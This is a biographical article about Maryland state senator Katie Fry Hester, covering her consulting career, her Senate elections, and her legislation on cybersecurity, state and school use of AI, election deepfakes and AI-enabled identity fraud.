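# Katie Fry Hester: Maryland state senator and technology legislator

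## Engineering, consulting and election to the Maryland Senate

Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic member of the Maryland Senate whose bills deal largely with cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and energy. Before entering politics, she spent about 20 years advising companies, governments and charities on sustainable development. She has represented District 9, which covers northern Howard County and a corner of Montgomery County, since January 9, 2019. She won a third four-year term in November 2026, and her second runs until January 13, 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Katie Hester*. The Maryland General Assembly's official profile, *Senator Katie Fry Hester*, lists her as a deputy majority whip, chair of the Senate Rules Committee and Senate chair of the Joint Committee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Biotechnology.

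### How the General Assembly works

Maryland's legislature, the General Assembly, has a Senate of 47 members and a House of Delegates of 141. Each legislative district elects one senator and three delegates. Membership is a part-time job that paid senators slightly more than $50,300 a year in 2022. The regular session begins in January and lasts 90 days. A bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of the session fails, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it the next year.

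The legislator who introduces a bill is its lead sponsor. The bill goes first to a standing committee of the sponsor's own chamber, then to a vote of that whole chamber, and then through the same steps in the other. Because the calendar is so short, a senator and a delegate often introduce matching bills, called cross-filed bills, in their own chambers at the same time. Each bill has its own number and proceeds separately, so one may become law while the other fails in committee. Joint committees are somewhat separate from this process. They have members from both chambers, usually with one chair from each, and mostly study a subject or oversee state agencies.

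A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Three-fifths of the members of each chamber, meaning 29 senators and 85 delegates, can override a veto. Democrats have had those numbers throughout Hester's time in office, and she has needed them even under a governor of her own party. She was lead sponsor of 25 bills in the 2025 session, by the count in Maryland Reporter's *A busy Senator, Katie Fry Hester, tackles energy, artificial intelligence*, and 11 of them reached Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat. Moore signed five and vetoed five, mostly over budgets and staffing, and the legislature overrode all five vetoes. (The eleventh may have become law without a signature; the article does not account for it.)

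### From Cornell to partnership consulting

Hester earned a Bachelor of Science in agricultural and biological engineering from Cornell University in 1997, though some profiles, including Maryland Reporter's, describe her as an environmental engineer. Her field of study applies engineering to farming, food production, soil and water. She then worked in consulting and research. From 1998 to 2001 she was a senior analyst at Arthur D. Little, a management consulting firm. Her official biographies don't describe her projects there.

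She then spent eight years at SustainAbility. John Elkington and Julia Hailes founded the firm in 1987, according to its successor, the SustainAbility Institute. The World Economic Forum's *SustainAbility* describes it as a for-profit cross between a consultancy, a think tank and a public interest group. In 1994 the firm introduced the "triple bottom line", the idea that a company should account for its social and environmental results as well as its profits. Hester was a senior advisor there until 2004. From 2005 to 2007 she managed its work on engaging stakeholders, the people a company affects, such as employees, neighbors, investors and campaigners. *Katie Fry Hester, Senior Advisor*, a profile by her later employer, The Partnering Initiative, adds that she ran a membership forum where multinational companies worked on accountability, reporting and disclosure. She also wrote or co-wrote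 a survey of sustainability reporting in Brazil and a 2006 worldwide survey. After a working sabbatical, she finished at the firm as manager of research and advocacy.

In 2009 she joined The Partnering Initiative as a senior associate. The British charity, which began as a joint venture of the University of Cambridge and the International Business Leaders Forum, trains people to run partnerships between companies, governments and nonprofits, and develops professional standards for that work. From 2013 to 2015 Hester directed its Business Partnership Action program, which supported locally run "hubs" in individual countries. Each hub brought together government, business, aid donors, United Nations agencies and nonprofits to look for projects that would serve both a company's interests and a development goal. She became director for the Americas in 2015. After her election to the Senate, The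 Partnering Initiative's profile *Katie Fry Hester* listed her as a senior advisor.

Over these years her clients and partners included Starbucks, McDonald's, Novartis, the World Bank, the conservation group WWF and the Pan American Health Organization. Her 2026 campaign website, *People Over Politics*, describes the period as 20 years in the private sector. The length is about right counting from her start at Arthur D. Little, but she spent the second half at a nonprofit.

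Hester specialized in negotiation and was professionally accredited as a "partnership broker" from 2005. Her campaign biography, *Meet Katie*, presents her legislative work in the same way, as finding common ground among people who disagree. None of her published profiles mentions work on software or computer security.

### The 2018 race

Hester traces her candidacy to the 2016 presidential election. In early 2026, during Trump's second term and her own re-election campaign, she told Maryland Reporter, "I was so worried about Trump in 2016", and said she wanted Maryland to have "strong state standing if the federal government goes haywire." Accounts from her first year in office instead emphasize her fear that the bitterness of national politics was spilling into her community.

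Hester joined Indivisible Howard County, part of a national network formed to resist Trump's agenda, and Do The Most Good, another liberal volunteer group. The Maryland State Archives' *Kathryn A. (Katie) Fry Hester* also lists a local schools group, Mobilize HoCo Schools. She attended the Women's March on Washington in January 2017. She also founded a small group, Building Bridges, to restore civility to local politics. She filed to run for the Senate on July 25, 2017, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *2018 Gubernatorial Primary Election State Candidates List* (2018).

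The district looked unpromising for a Democrat. It then combined part of Howard County with part of Carroll County, which is heavily Republican, and no Democrat had held its Senate seat since 1994. The local news site Maryland Matters reported in *Senate Democrats See Rare Pickup Opportunity in Howard-Carroll District* that Trump had carried the district by more than 7 points in 2016 and Larry Hogan, the Republican governor, had carried it by 40 points in 2014. The incumbent, Gail Bates, had served 13 years in the House of Delegates before her four in the Senate. Bates first had to survive a primary challenge from the right by Reid Novotny, a military veteran, while Hester ran unopposed in her primary. By mid-August, Hester had more money in hand than Bates, $77,165 to $53,834.

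Hester called herself a centrist, and her platform mostly fit that description. Her priorities were public schools, alternative energy, affordable health care, infrastructure, and help for small businesses and farmers. To help historic Ellicott City, which floods had devastated twice in two years, she proposed increasing state funding and forming public-private partnerships to build stormwater ponds. She said she agreed with Bates that the tax code needed revising.

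In her answers to a voter questionnaire in The Baltimore Sun's *2018 Maryland election results* (2018), Hester backed universal pre-kindergarten and higher pay for teachers, and proposed funding the raises by reserving the state's gambling revenue for education. She wanted Maryland to study other states' experience before it legalized recreational marijuana, and thought most police departments had managed their own discipline effectively. She also favored a nonpartisan, independent body to draw election districts, which she said would "encourage elected officials to appeal to more moderate voters."

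Hester did not mention cybersecurity or artificial intelligence in these answers. The newspaper's questions did not cover either subject, but she also left both out of the priorities she gave Maryland Matters. She mentioned technology only briefly, as when she warned that officials' use of email and virtual meetings must not shut the public out.

Hester won by 33,493 votes to 32,347, a margin of 1,146, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Official 2018 Gubernatorial General Election results for State Senator* (2018). A margin of 531 votes also still circulates, but that figure comes from her campaign, which gave it to Maryland Matters on November 9, three days after the election, while officials were still counting absentee ballots. Bates conceded that day.

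According to the Maryland State Board of Elections, Bates won the election-day vote by 2,884 and Hester won early voting by 3,038, which put Hester 154 votes ahead before the absentee and provisional ballots. Those ballots added 992 votes to her lead, which had stood at 531 partway through the count.

Hester lost the Carroll County part of the district by 2,828 votes but won the Howard County part by 3,974. She was the only Democrat to unseat a Republican senator in Maryland that year, while Republicans gained a net one seat in the Senate.

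### A new district and two re-elections

Maryland redraws its legislative districts after each census. The General Assembly can adopt its own plan by joint resolution, which the governor cannot veto, as Ballotpedia's *Maryland State Senate District 9* explains. The Democratic majority did so in 2022, partly to help Hester keep her seat, according to Bethesda Magazine. The plan removed the Carroll County section from District 9 and added a strip of northern Montgomery County around Clarksburg and Damascus. Hester was among those who benefited, although she had endorsed an independent redistricting commission four years earlier. Candidates ran in the new districts in November 2022, and Hester began representing hers on January 11, 2023.

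| Year | Opponent | Hester | Opponent's votes | Margin | Counties in the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Gail Bates (incumbent) | 33,493 (50.8%) | 32,347 (49.1%) | 1,146 | Howard, Carroll |
| 2022 | Reid Novotny | 31,214 (57.9%) | 22,637 (42.0%) | 8,577 | Howard, Montgomery |
| 2026 | Ben Hightower | 37,614 (67.6%) | 17,961 (32.3%) | 19,653 | Howard, Montgomery |

The 2018 returns allow a rough estimate of how much the new map helped Hester. Counting only the Howard County ballots, she would have won that year by 7.4 percentage points instead of 1.7. The Montgomery County strip added a smaller advantage, with about 5,000 Democrats and 3,000 Republicans among some 10,750 voters. Hester won in 2022 by almost 16 points, so the map accounts for a good part of her improvement but probably not all of it. This estimate ignores any changes to the lines within Howard County.

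A large spending advantage also helped Hester in 2022. Her opponent, Reid Novotny, had lost the Republican primary in 2018 and had since been appointed to the House of Delegates. Observers widely considered the race the most competitive Senate contest in the state. Bethesda Magazine reported that between July and late October, Hester's committee spent nearly $390,000 and the Senate Democrats' campaign fund gave her another $186,000 worth of advertising and mailings, while Novotny spent $50,700.

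In mailings, Novotny called Hester "far left" and claimed she voted with the left 98 percent of the time. Hester answered that she had passed more than 25 bills with bipartisan support. Center Maryland's *Closely watched race pits incumbent Hester vs. 'future state Senator' Novotny* (2022) quotes a Novotny email that also put Hester's 2018 margin at less than half of one percent, though the official figure is more than three times that.

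Hester told Maryland Reporter that her district was 40 percent Republican when she first won, and that half of those Republicans then became independents. She now puts it at about 40 percent independent, 40 percent Democratic and 20 percent Republican. These are rough estimates, and her explanation omits the removal of Carroll County, which took thousands of Republicans out of the district without any of them changing their registration.

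By 2026 the seat was no longer close. Hester had no primary opponent and received 12,153 votes, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Official 2026 Gubernatorial Primary Election Results for State Senator* (2026). She ran as an "independent-minded" legislator under the slogan "People Over Politics", and her website listed "Standing up to Trump" among her priorities. On November 3, Hester beat Hightower, the Republican nominee, by more than two to one. By November 10, she had raised $675,883 to Hightower's $17,797.

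Hester's share of the vote rose 9.7 points from 2022 to 2026. Most of that gain appears to reflect a statewide shift toward Democrats, who took 35 of the 47 Senate seats. The Democratic share rose 9.5 points in District 4, which covers most of Frederick County, enough to unseat a Republican incumbent. It rose 9.1 points in District 2, in the west of the state, where the Democrat lost. The long-term shift in Hester's district is larger than the change in any one election. Trump carried the old District 9 in 2016, and Kamala Harris carried the new one by 26 points in 2024.

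## Committee posts and cybersecurity work from 2019

Hester has served on three standing committees, and Senate leaders have given her more senior posts since 2023. The dates below come from the Maryland General Assembly's list of her assignments.

| Post | Dates | What the post involves |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial Proceedings Committee | 2019–20 | Voting on bills about courts, crime and civil law |
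| Education, Health, and Environmental Affairs Committee | 2020–23 | Voting on bills in those fields, and on two of her main cybersecurity bills |
| Education, Energy, and the Environment Committee | Since 2023 | Voting on bills in those fields |
| Deputy majority whip | Since 2023 | Helping Democratic leaders count and secure votes |
| Chair of that committee's energy subcommittee | Since 2026 (member since 2023) | Leading detailed work on energy bills |
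| Chair of the Senate Rules Committee | Since 2026 | Deciding, with its members, whether late-filed bills get hearings and votes |

According to the Maryland State Archives, her time on the first two committees ended a year earlier. She has also served on the joint audit committee since 2019 and, since 2023, on the joint legislative ethics committee, which handles complaints against lawmakers in private. She was Senate co-chair of the Joint Committee on Protocol from 2020 to 2023 and has been Senate chair of the Joint Committee on Fair Practices and State Personnel Oversight since 2025.

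The Rules chair has limited power because the committee meets only when the Senate President calls it. In early 2026, a House bill to redraw Maryland's congressional districts and eliminate the state's only Republican seat was before the committee. Senate President Bill Ferguson opposed the bill, and Hester told Maryland Reporter that the committee had no plans to meet.

### The 2019 minimum wage vote

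Two months into her first term, Hester voted with her party to override Governor Hogan's veto of a bill raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour. Some employers in her district feared higher labor costs, and Senate Republicans argued that the increase would lead to job losses. Hester was tempted to vote with the Republicans, but she saw the override as a step toward economic equity.

She had also tried to soften the bill by supporting Republican proposals to set different wages in different parts of the state and offering an amendment to give certain small businesses more time to comply. Senate Democrats rejected both ideas. In April 2019 she convened a group of Democratic and Republican senators, including Republican Mary Beth Carozza, to look at aid for small businesses. She continued to work with some of the same Republicans after that spring.

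### The joint cybersecurity committee

Hester became Senate chair of the joint cybersecurity committee in 2019, her first year in office. The Senate President appoints the committee's six senators, and the House Speaker appoints its six delegates. Under the law in Justia's *2021 Maryland Statutes* (2021), they jointly choose a senator and a delegate as co-chairs, who take turns presiding. A newcomer could therefore get the job without seniority. Her official biographies give no reason for her selection.

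By law, the committee must evaluate the state's cybersecurity systems and related job training and economic development programs, and recommend ways to promote the cybersecurity, IT and biotechnology industries. It can also examine any related issue the co-chairs choose, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Government § 2-10A-13*. It reports to the governor and legislative leaders every December but does not vote on bills.

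In practice, the co-chairs' main power is to set the agenda and question officials. In 2021 the committee met three times between sessions, mostly to discuss cybersecurity and outdated government technology (Joint Committee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Biotechnology, 2021). At the first meeting, a federal agency described the free security assessments it offers to state and local governments.

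Hester also sits on the Maryland Cybersecurity Council, an advisory body of members from government, business and universities that the state attorney general chairs. It assesses risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and recommends legislation. The General Assembly dates her membership from 2022, but the Maryland Cybersecurity Council (2021) reported that the attorney general appointed her in 2019. The earlier date is almost certainly right, since the council's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) list her as a member in June 2021. By then she was speaking for its subcommittee on education and workforce development, and she described two bills on cybersecurity job training that had failed in 2020 and 2021.

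### The attacks and the 2021 study

Several attacks made cybersecurity a pressing issue for the legislature. Most involved ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2019 ransomware made Baltimore City's computer systems unusable for weeks, at an estimated cost of $18 million. In November 2020 an attack on Baltimore County's public schools shut 115,000 students out of their online classes. Classes stopped for three days and the schools permanently lost some files, according to the R Street Institute's *In 2022, Maryland legislators should take the opportunity to harden cybersecurity infrastructure*. The attack cost $7.7 million, according to Maryland Matters' *Cybersecurity Report Finds Lack of Risk Assessments by State Agencies*. In 2021 attackers disrupted the towns of Leonardtown and North Beach, where issuing water bills became difficult.

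The December 2021 attack on the Maryland Department of Health crippled many of its systems and delayed the release of COVID-19 data during the Omicron wave. Hester said in March 2022 that repairing the network would cost $50 million. Her later summary for a legislative hearing, which the Maryland General Assembly (2023) published, lists $40.4 million for the repairs. Another $9.6 million went to security assessments at state agencies, bringing the total to $50 million.

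By then, a study that Hester had helped start was almost finished. She and her House co-chair had asked the Maryland Cybersecurity Council to recommend changes for the 2022 session, and she then led the work with Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland's Center for Health and Homeland Security. She also helped turn the study into bills. Together, these roles gave her far more influence than the joint committee's formal powers would have.

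The study, dated December 22, 2021, drew on a survey of 89 units of state government, 70 of which responded. More than 60 percent had not performed a cybersecurity risk assessment, and more than half had no target for how quickly to restore their systems after a failure. About 40 percent had at least one "legacy" system, meaning technology too old to update easily.

Agencies then ran their own cybersecurity, with separate staffs and budgets. The study recommended putting both under central control and giving local governments more money and technical help. The state's chief information security officer, Chip Stewart, conducted the agency survey but would not tell the study's leaders which agencies were weakest. At a hearing, Stewart also declined to tell Hester whether the health department had met the state's minimum standards when it was attacked.

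### The 2022 laws

In a 2019 executive order, Hogan created Stewart's post and an Office of Security Management within the Department of Information Technology. In 2021 Hester and Republican senator Bryan Simonaire sponsored SB 69, which would have put that arrangement into law and required agencies to certify that they met minimum standards, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2021). The bill did not become law.

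Hester introduced a larger package of bills in 2022, and Delegate Pat Young, her House co-chair, introduced matching ones. Three became law that May: Hester's SB 754 and SB 812, and Young's HB 1205, the House version of her SB 811. Hester's SB 780, the package's Cybersecurity Governance Act, failed, according to the Maryland Association of Counties' *2022 End of Session Wrap-Up* (2022).

SB 812 deals mainly with state agencies. It wrote the security office into law and made the chief information security officer's appointment subject to Senate approval. Under the law, as the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2022) explains, agencies must:

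- undergo an outside security assessment at least every two years,
- report security incidents to the chief information security officer, and
- certify that they meet minimum standards, with independent auditors reviewing most certifications.

If an agency had not fixed the problems auditors found by July 1, 2024, the security office had to bring it into compliance, for example by taking administrative control of its systems. The office can also disconnect a vulnerable system.

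SB 754, the Local Cybersecurity Support Act, requires counties, school systems and local health departments to prepare a plan for responding to cyberattacks and assess their own readiness. Towns and cities are exempt from those two duties, but every local government must report incidents. Local governments also had to certify that they met the state's minimum standards, though those that fell short would receive guidance instead of a state takeover. To help local governments, the law provided staff for a cyber preparedness unit in the emergency management department and created a center for sharing information about threats.

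HB 1205, the Modernize Maryland Act, set up a commission to advise on replacing old technology and a fund to help local governments improve their security. Water and sewer systems that serve at least 10,000 users and receive state aid must assess their vulnerability to attack. Hester and Young first proposed paying for new state systems with $1.5 billion in bonds. Young said in March they were dropping that plan and looking for another source of funding, according to Maryland Matters' *Lawmakers Introduce Bills to Bolster State Cybersecurity*. Hester estimated that modernizing the health department's old systems alone would cost about $2 billion.

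The Maryland Department of Legislative Services estimated first-year state costs of $17.3 million for SB 812, $6.5 million for SB 754 and $13.1 million for the modernization bill. Those figures total almost $37 million, but some costs appear to be counted twice. The estimates for SB 812 and SB 754 both include about $6.1 million for the same 40 new employees and their software, and the estimates for SB 812 and the modernization bill both include the same $10 million round of agency assessments. Without the overlap, the estimated first-year cost of the three laws is about $21 million. Local governments faced further costs, with assessments running from $15,000 to $100,000 each.

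These sums were small next to the new technology budget. Lawmakers approved $200 million for cybersecurity and almost $334 million for IT projects, according to Route Fifty's *Maryland ramps up cybersecurity* (2022). Hester put the total at $570 million.

### Objections and amendments

The original SB 812 would have put all state agencies' IT under the Department of Information Technology. Some agencies resisted. Hester replied that "the ones that are pushing back have major infractions" in their audits. She said the transportation department, for example, had asked for an exemption even though auditors had found that it had not properly secured more than 10 million pieces of personal information. A department spokeswoman answered that no one had compromised the information. She said the problem was a program that displayed full Social Security numbers on employees' screens, and that the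 department had fixed it in 2021.

The Maryland Judicial Conference (2022) objected that requiring the judiciary to certify its compliance to an executive department would violate the separation of powers. The Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, also opposed SB 812, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2022). County governments supported the bills but asked for amendments. They wanted help with insurance and outdated systems, and their association's legislative director had warned against a "one-size-fits-all" approach.

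The final law centralized control of IT policy but made concessions to the agencies and the courts. It let agencies keep their own IT units and ordered a plan for centralizing cybersecurity later. It also exempted the courts, the legislature, the attorney general, the comptroller and the treasurer from the IT department's oversight. Hester got the assessments and reporting rules she wanted, but only a first step toward the central control her study had recommended.

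Maryland Matters' *Hogan Signs Cybersecurity, Public Health, Transportation Bills into Law* reported that Senate Republicans thought the bills were too broad and hastily written. On April 7, four days before the session ended, Republican senator J.B. Jennings moved to delay the House version of SB 812. The Maryland Senate rejected the motion, 29 to 16, but postponed Hester's own bill until the next day. It then adopted two amendments from Hester and one from Jennings, and passed SB 812 by 45 to 2, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *State Government* (2022). Jennings eventually became a co-sponsor.

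The Senate passed SB 754 by 44 to 2. Simonaire, Hester's partner on the 2021 bill, cast one of the two votes against it. The House of Delegates passed SB 754 by 105 to 26 at 11:26 p.m. on April 11, about half an hour before the session ended.

According to Hester's summary for the March 2023 hearing on SB 868, a bill to revise the 2022 framework, the IT department had assessed 75 units across 61 agencies, hired directors for state and local cybersecurity, and opened the information-sharing center. But it had not yet assessed the health department, whose breach was a major reason the laws passed, and the state had no timeline for adding the new security requirements to its contracts. The Maryland Municipal League supported SB 868, saying it would ensure that the state did not use incident reports to penalize local governments.

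### Protecting critical infrastructure

The 2022 laws did little for privately owned systems such as electric utilities. Hester introduced a separate bill for them that year, SB 810. It proposed offering grants for security improvements and giving the Public Service Commission cybersecurity duties, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Cybersecurity* (2022). A House committee rejected the companion House bill.

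In 2023 she tried again with SB 800, which focused on the commission and the utilities it regulates. SB 800 stalled in the House Rules Committee, but Delegate Lily Qi's matching bill, HB 969, passed both chambers. HB 969 requires the commission to employ cybersecurity experts and to consider protection against cyberattacks when it regulates utilities, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2023).

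Hester's SB 825 of 2026 extends the state's role beyond utilities. It creates a Critical Infrastructure Protection Branch in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, where agencies share intelligence about threats. As introduced, the bill directed the branch to identify threats and decide which facilities most needed protection. The final law also directs the emergency management department to act after an attack on critical infrastructure. Infrastructure owners and operators can now join the information-sharing center that SB 754 created, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Public Safety*.

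The Maryland Public Service Commission told lawmakers that the House version would give its cybersecurity office a new and continuous duty to determine threat levels. The bill still passed its final votes 43 to 0 in the Senate and 132 to 0 in the House of Delegates, and it took effect on July 1, 2026. Its co-sponsors included Carozza, from the 2019 small-business group, and Simonaire, who had voted against SB 754 four years earlier.

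## Bills on artificial intelligence and data centers, 2024 to 2026

Hester's first AI law, like her 2022 cybersecurity laws, required agencies to list the technology they used and the Department of Information Technology to write rules for it. In the next two sessions she introduced bills on AI in schools, courts, elections, fraud and consumer products. Most of her proposals about public bodies or individual wrongdoers became law, some on the second try, but her bills to regulate technology companies stalled.

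The table covers Hester's bills that the Maryland General Assembly indexed under *Artificial Intelligence -see also- Biometrics* for 2025 and 2026, plus SB 818, SB 141 and SB 602. SB 705 and SB 826 concern technology more broadly.

| Year | Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 818 | State agencies' use of AI | Signed May 9 |
| 2025 | SB 361 | Fraud to influence voters | Passed the Senate, failed in the House |
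| 2025 | SB 655 | AI evidence clinic for the courts | Vetoed, then enacted by override |
| 2025 | SB 704 | Evaluation of AI in public schools | Failed in committee |
| 2025 | SB 705 | Oversight of large state IT projects | Law without the governor's signature |
| 2025 | SB 904 | Registry and tax for data brokers | Failed in committee |
| 2025 | SB 905 | Identity fraud using AI | Failed in committee |
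| 2025 | SB 906 | AI guidelines and training for schools | Failed in committee |
| 2025 | SB 936 | Duties for companies that make or use high-risk AI | Failed in committee |
| 2026 | SB 8 | Identity fraud using AI | Signed May 12 |
| 2026 | SB 141 | Election deepfakes | Signed May 12 |
| 2026 | SB 597 | AI partnership at the state universities | Signed May 26 |
| 2026 | SB 602 | Algorithmic Addiction Fund | Failed |
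| 2026 | SB 616 | Registry for data brokers | Still in committee on March 26 |
| 2026 | SB 720 | AI in public schools | Signed May 26 |
| 2026 | SB 826 | Tax credit for investors in emerging technology | Still in committee on March 26 |
| 2026 | SB 827 | Chatbots | Failed in committee |

### The 2024 law on state agencies

SB 818, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024, requires each state agency to inventory its "high-risk" AI systems, broadly those that could affect people's rights or safety. It also created a Governor's AI Subcabinet. The IT department had to consult the subcabinet and adopt policies by December 1, 2024, on how agencies develop, buy, use and assess high-risk systems. Since July 1, 2025, agencies may buy or deploy a new AI system only if it complies. Public four-year universities had to set their own policies, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative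 Services.

Hester was the lead sponsor and did not carry the bill on the governor's behalf. Her 18 co-sponsors included Senate President Ferguson and Simonaire, her Republican partner on the 2021 cybersecurity bill. The Senate passed the 2024 bill 45 to 0 and the House of Delegates passed it 136 to 0, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024). The State of Maryland's *Legislation*, a list of the state's AI laws, lists it first, as the "keystone bill."

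The limits on buying AI did not apply to public schools, and the law placed no duties on private companies. Hester tried to cover both in her 2025 bills.

### The 2025 session

The most ambitious of the 2025 bills, SB 936, would have set consumer protection requirements for developers of high-risk AI and for "deployers," the businesses that use it. The Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on February 27, but the bill did not advance. The legislature instead passed HB 956, a delegate's bill that created a workgroup to study much the same subject, including the duties of developers and deployers and the attorney general's power to enforce consumer protections. The workgroup's first report was due on July 1, 2026.

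Hester's school bills, SB 704 and SB 906, also made little progress, with one hearing each. The House of Delegates passed HB 1391, its version of SB 906, but it failed in the Senate's education committee, where Hester sits.

Her election bill, SB 361, passed the Senate 39 to 8. The House passed its matching bill, HB 525, which would have banned using deepfakes to influence voters. Neither chamber passed the other's bill, so both failed.

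SB 655 set up a pilot program, the AI Evidence Clinic, to provide Maryland's trial courts with expert witnesses on AI. When a judge determines that someone may have used AI to create or alter electronic evidence, the experts testify about whether it is authentic. Governor Moore vetoed the bill on May 16, 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Maryland State Senator Katie Hester*. The General Assembly overrode the veto in a special session later that year. It was one of the five vetoes of Hester's bills that lawmakers overrode.

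SB 705, on large state IT projects, became law without Moore's signature. It is almost certainly the eleventh bill missing from Maryland Reporter's account of the session.

### The AI Ready Schools Act

In 2026 Hester combined her two school proposals into a larger bill, SB 720, and Delegate Eric Ebersole introduced the matching HB 1057. Both bills direct the State Department of Education to publish guidance on the safe and ethical use of AI. Within 120 days of its release, each local school system must adopt a policy that follows the guidance. Each must also appoint an AI coordinator from its central office staff and buy only AI tools that meet the IT department's standards. The purchasing requirement extends part of the 2024 law to the schools it had left out.

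Explaining the bill, Hester told WBAL-TV that she was "super concerned" about how children interact with AI, according to AfroTech's *This state just passed a bill requiring AI literacy for K-12 students*.

Lawmakers kept the 120-day rule but changed much of the rest.

| Provision | As introduced | After amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Checking AI tools | Morgan State University or another four-year institution helps the department certify tools every year | The department publishes a rubric, or scoring guide, which school systems must use to choose their own tools |
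| Teacher training | A statewide program in which trained teachers teach others, with pay, time or license credit for participants | The department provides training on set topics, including privacy, academic integrity and overdependence on AI |
| Separate guidance | For students, educators and administrators | Also for parents and guardians |
| Advisory panel | Permanent; writes examples of AI in the curriculum and reports on screen time | Expires May 31, 2028; recommends how to keep state standards up to date |
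| State cost in the first year | $1.05 million | $610,100 |

The change to the rubric let school systems pick tools without waiting for the state to certify them, but it also left them with more of the work. Morgan State may still help a school system that asks.

School systems mainly raised concerns about staffing and time with the Maryland Department of Legislative Services. Anne Arundel and St. Mary's counties expected to hire AI specialists. Montgomery County expected to need a new coordinator and help from several departments to write a policy within 120 days. Baltimore City already had an official leading its work on AI, but it was unclear whether that person could take on the new duties. The department's analysts added that paying teachers to attend training and hiring substitutes could be a meaningful expense even if the sessions were short.

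The House version addressed the concern about training time by requiring the training to take place either during work time already set aside for professional development or as a course that counts toward renewing a teaching license. It kept the 120-day deadline, and the analysts still thought local costs could rise significantly.

The state's estimate fell largely because the department no longer had to test AI products itself. The original estimate included four new employees and $350,000 a year for hardware and software to test them. The later estimate, from the Maryland Department of Legislative Services, covers three employees and $150,000 to develop the training. Lawmakers had budgeted $500,000 on the condition that the bill passed.

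The education department also said it would need $1.4 million a year for online training licenses. The analysts left that sum out of their estimate because cheaper methods might be available. The department's figure is hard to believe anyway, because it assumes about 400,000 teachers in a state with roughly 900,000 public school students.

SB 720 passed the Senate 41 to 0 in March. The House amended it and passed it 129 to 8 on April 13, the last day of the session, and the Senate accepted the changes 45 to 0 that day, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026). HB 1057 also passed the House but stopped in the Senate Rules Committee, which Hester chairs. This made no practical difference, because Moore signed SB 720 on May 26 and it took effect on June 1.

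The act required school systems to adopt AI policies by October 22, 2026, which implies that the department released its guidance in late June. The department could move that quickly because it had been working on guidelines since the fall of 2025, before Hester introduced the bill. Richard Kincaid, a department official, told Cecil TV for *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies* that the guidelines emphasize safety and help teachers use AI without depending on it.

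The bill requires the advisory panel to report every December 1 starting in 2027, but the panel expires in May 2028, so it will report only once unless lawmakers extend it.

### Election deepfakes

SB 141 was Hester's second attempt at an election deepfake law. The bill makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly create, use or spread a deepfake to produce materially false information about an election. Prosecutors must show that the person intended to affect whether or how someone votes, to misrepresent voting procedures or results, or to influence whether someone signs a ballot petition. They must also show that the deepfake harmed a voter or petition, or was meant to. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

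The law also gives election officials new powers over false claims about voting, whether or not a deepfake is involved. When the state elections administrator receives a credible report of such a claim, the administrator must publish a correction and may ask a court to order the claim removed. The State Board of Elections can sue to recover the cost of correcting the claim. To win damages, the board needs clear and convincing evidence that the defendant spread the claim deliberately or recklessly.

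The state prosecutor's office, the elections board and the watchdog group Common Cause supported the bill. So did Ben Yelin, who had led the 2021 cybersecurity study with Hester. Several industry groups supported it only with amendments, according to the Maryland General Assembly's witness list. They included the technology groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, the film industry's trade association and the region's broadcasters.

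The final text has exemptions that address many of the concerns such groups would probably have. They cover satire and parody, news outlets that label a deepfake as false, and broadcasters that meet certain conditions. Officials cannot seek a court order against an online platform over something a user posted. The broadcasters' association, which had asked for amendments at the Senate hearing in January, supported the bill outright at the House hearing in April.

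The Senate passed SB 141 by 44 to 0 in February, after adopting a further amendment from Hester. The House then amended the bill and passed it 95 to 35 (Maryland General Assembly, *Election Law*, 2026). On April 13 the Senate rejected the House's changes, and the two chambers appointed a conference committee, with Hester as one of the Senate's three negotiators.

The negotiators agreed on a text that evening. The House passed it 85 to 38, and the Senate passed it 28 to 4 at 11:26 p.m., about half an hour before the session ended. Votes in favor in the Senate fell from 44 to 28 mainly because 15 senators, most of them Democrats, did not vote. The four senators who voted no were all Republicans.

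Moore signed the bill on May 12, and it took effect on June 1, in time for the November election. Maryland was the 30th state to enact an election deepfake law, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026).

### Identity fraud

SB 8 followed a case at Pikesville High School in Baltimore County. The school's athletic director had used AI to impersonate the principal and ruin the principal's reputation. Maryland had no law on AI impersonation, so prosecutors charged the athletic director with disturbing school operations, The Banner reported. The athletic director received a four-month jail sentence.

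SB 8 makes it a felony to use AI or a deepfake, with fraudulent intent, to harm someone through impersonation. The same applies to making false records to harm someone, obtain personal information or gain something of value. The law defines harm as physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damages. The definition does not include damage to reputation, though such damage could lead to the listed harms.

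The penalty is up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, or 10 years and $15,000 if there are two or more victims. SB 8 also makes it a misdemeanor to assume another person's identity without AI in order to harm or harass them, with a maximum of one year in prison and a $500 fine. Victims of the AI offenses can also sue and ask a court to stop the conduct.

Hester's original text would have covered impersonation intended merely to "mislead," but the Senate Judicial Proceedings Committee removed that word and required an intent to cause harm. The narrower bill passed the Senate 45 to 0 and the House 132 to 0, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026), and took effect on October 1, 2026. Its 12 co-sponsors included Republican senator William Folden, one of the four who voted against SB 141.

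### Jobs and training

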